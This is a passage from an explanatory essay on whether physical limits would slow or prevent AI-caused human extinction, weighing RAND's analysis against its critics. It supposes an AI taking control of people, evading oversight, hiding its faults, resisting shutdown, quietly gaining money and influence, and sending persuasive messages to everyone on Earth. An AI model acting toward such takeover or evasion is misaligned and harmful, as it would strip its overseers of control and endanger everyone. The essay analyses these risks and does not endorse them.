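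The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND's standard was too demanding. It argued that an AI would only have to take control, which might require killing few people, and could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. The group also objected that a superintelligence might find ways to cause extinction that RAND's three researchers did not think of.

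The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI without soldiers or robots would need many people to obey it. But the group is right that control matters more than the number of immediate deaths. A commenter complained that the reply contained no concrete strategy. That is a fair criticism of the reply's evidence, although nobody can list every strategy open to a more capable opponent.

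Present systems do not meet RAND's conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. No known physical limit prevents AI from improving at any of these.

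### Dangers that need little energy

Physical limits barely affect dangers that need little energy or computation. If the world's 12,000 nuclear warheads average 200 kilotons each, together they would release about as much energy as humanity uses in six days. A disease needs even less, because it gets its energy from the people it infects. Ron Sender, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated in 2021 that all the coronavirus particles in the world at any one time during the pandemic weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms.

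Writing persuasive messages also takes little computation. A model with 100 billion parameters could write a different thousand-token message to each of eight billion people with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3% of the computation used to train Grok 4. An operation count can't establish whether anyone would believe the messages.

Biology and human behaviour protect against these extinction risks more than physics does. An AI designing a weapon would still have to test it, and some tests take time. People who distrust what they read are harder to manipulate, and isolated communities are harder to infect.

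### Displacement by industrial growth

AI could also cause extinction without trying to. Suppose machines that no longer need people keep expanding their industry, and their energy use doubles every year. In less than seven years, either the waste heat would be dangerous or, if the energy came from solar panels like today's, the panels would cover more than a third of all land. About a year and a half later, the panels would cover the rest, including every farm.

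If physics capped energy use at ten times the present level, industry could neither overheat the planet nor cover it with solar panels. The actual limit is far higher than people could survive, because machines can tolerate much more heat than people can and don't need farmland. Freitas calculated that solar-powered machines covering all land would need about 2.6 years to build as much mass as all living things contain.

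RAND concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone intended it, but the three routes it examined did not include displacement by industry. An industry indifferent to people could displace them as cities displace wildlife. It would first have to gain control of the land. People would see its solar panels and factories spreading for years, and a government that still had power could stop the expansion.

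Moving industry into space would relieve the pressure on Earth, but a complete swarm of solar collectors could block its sunlight. Leaving a gap would give up very little energy, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky has replied that the small size of a loss is not enough reason to accept it, since billionaires don't give money to everyone who asks for a tiny share of their fortune. Whether the machines left a gap would therefore depend on what they valued or on whether people could still enforce an agreement.

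### Do the limits buy time?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect shortages of data, power or money only to delay superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that general intelligence does not require a power station, because the human body runs on about 100 watts. They also think an AI could overpower humanity without being vastly superior, because groups of people have often dominated others with small advantages in technology and planning. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. But the Spanish who conquered Mexico also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents.

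The ceilings are far too high to offer much protection, because nothing in physics stops AI below the level at which it would become dangerous. Bottlenecks could still help, since even a delay of a few years can matter if people use the time.

Cannell points out that a sudden leap would give people only one chance to get AI safety right, whereas gradual progress lets them learn from the failures of weaker systems. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can learn to solve real problems only through slow and expensive experience in the world, and calls this "great news" if true. But lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, especially if the stronger ones have learned to hide their faults. Extra time also helps an AI that is quietly gaining money and influence.

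Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Physical bottlenecks matter most for the last two. The largest training runs need gigawatt data centres, which are hard to hide, and most advanced chips come from TSMC, so governments that wanted to slow AI down could start with the data centres and the chip supply.

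That advantage shrinks as software improves. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous training run to a thousandth of what Colossus 2 provides, about 1,500 H100s would be enough. Thousands of organisations could afford that many, and inspectors would struggle much more to find them.
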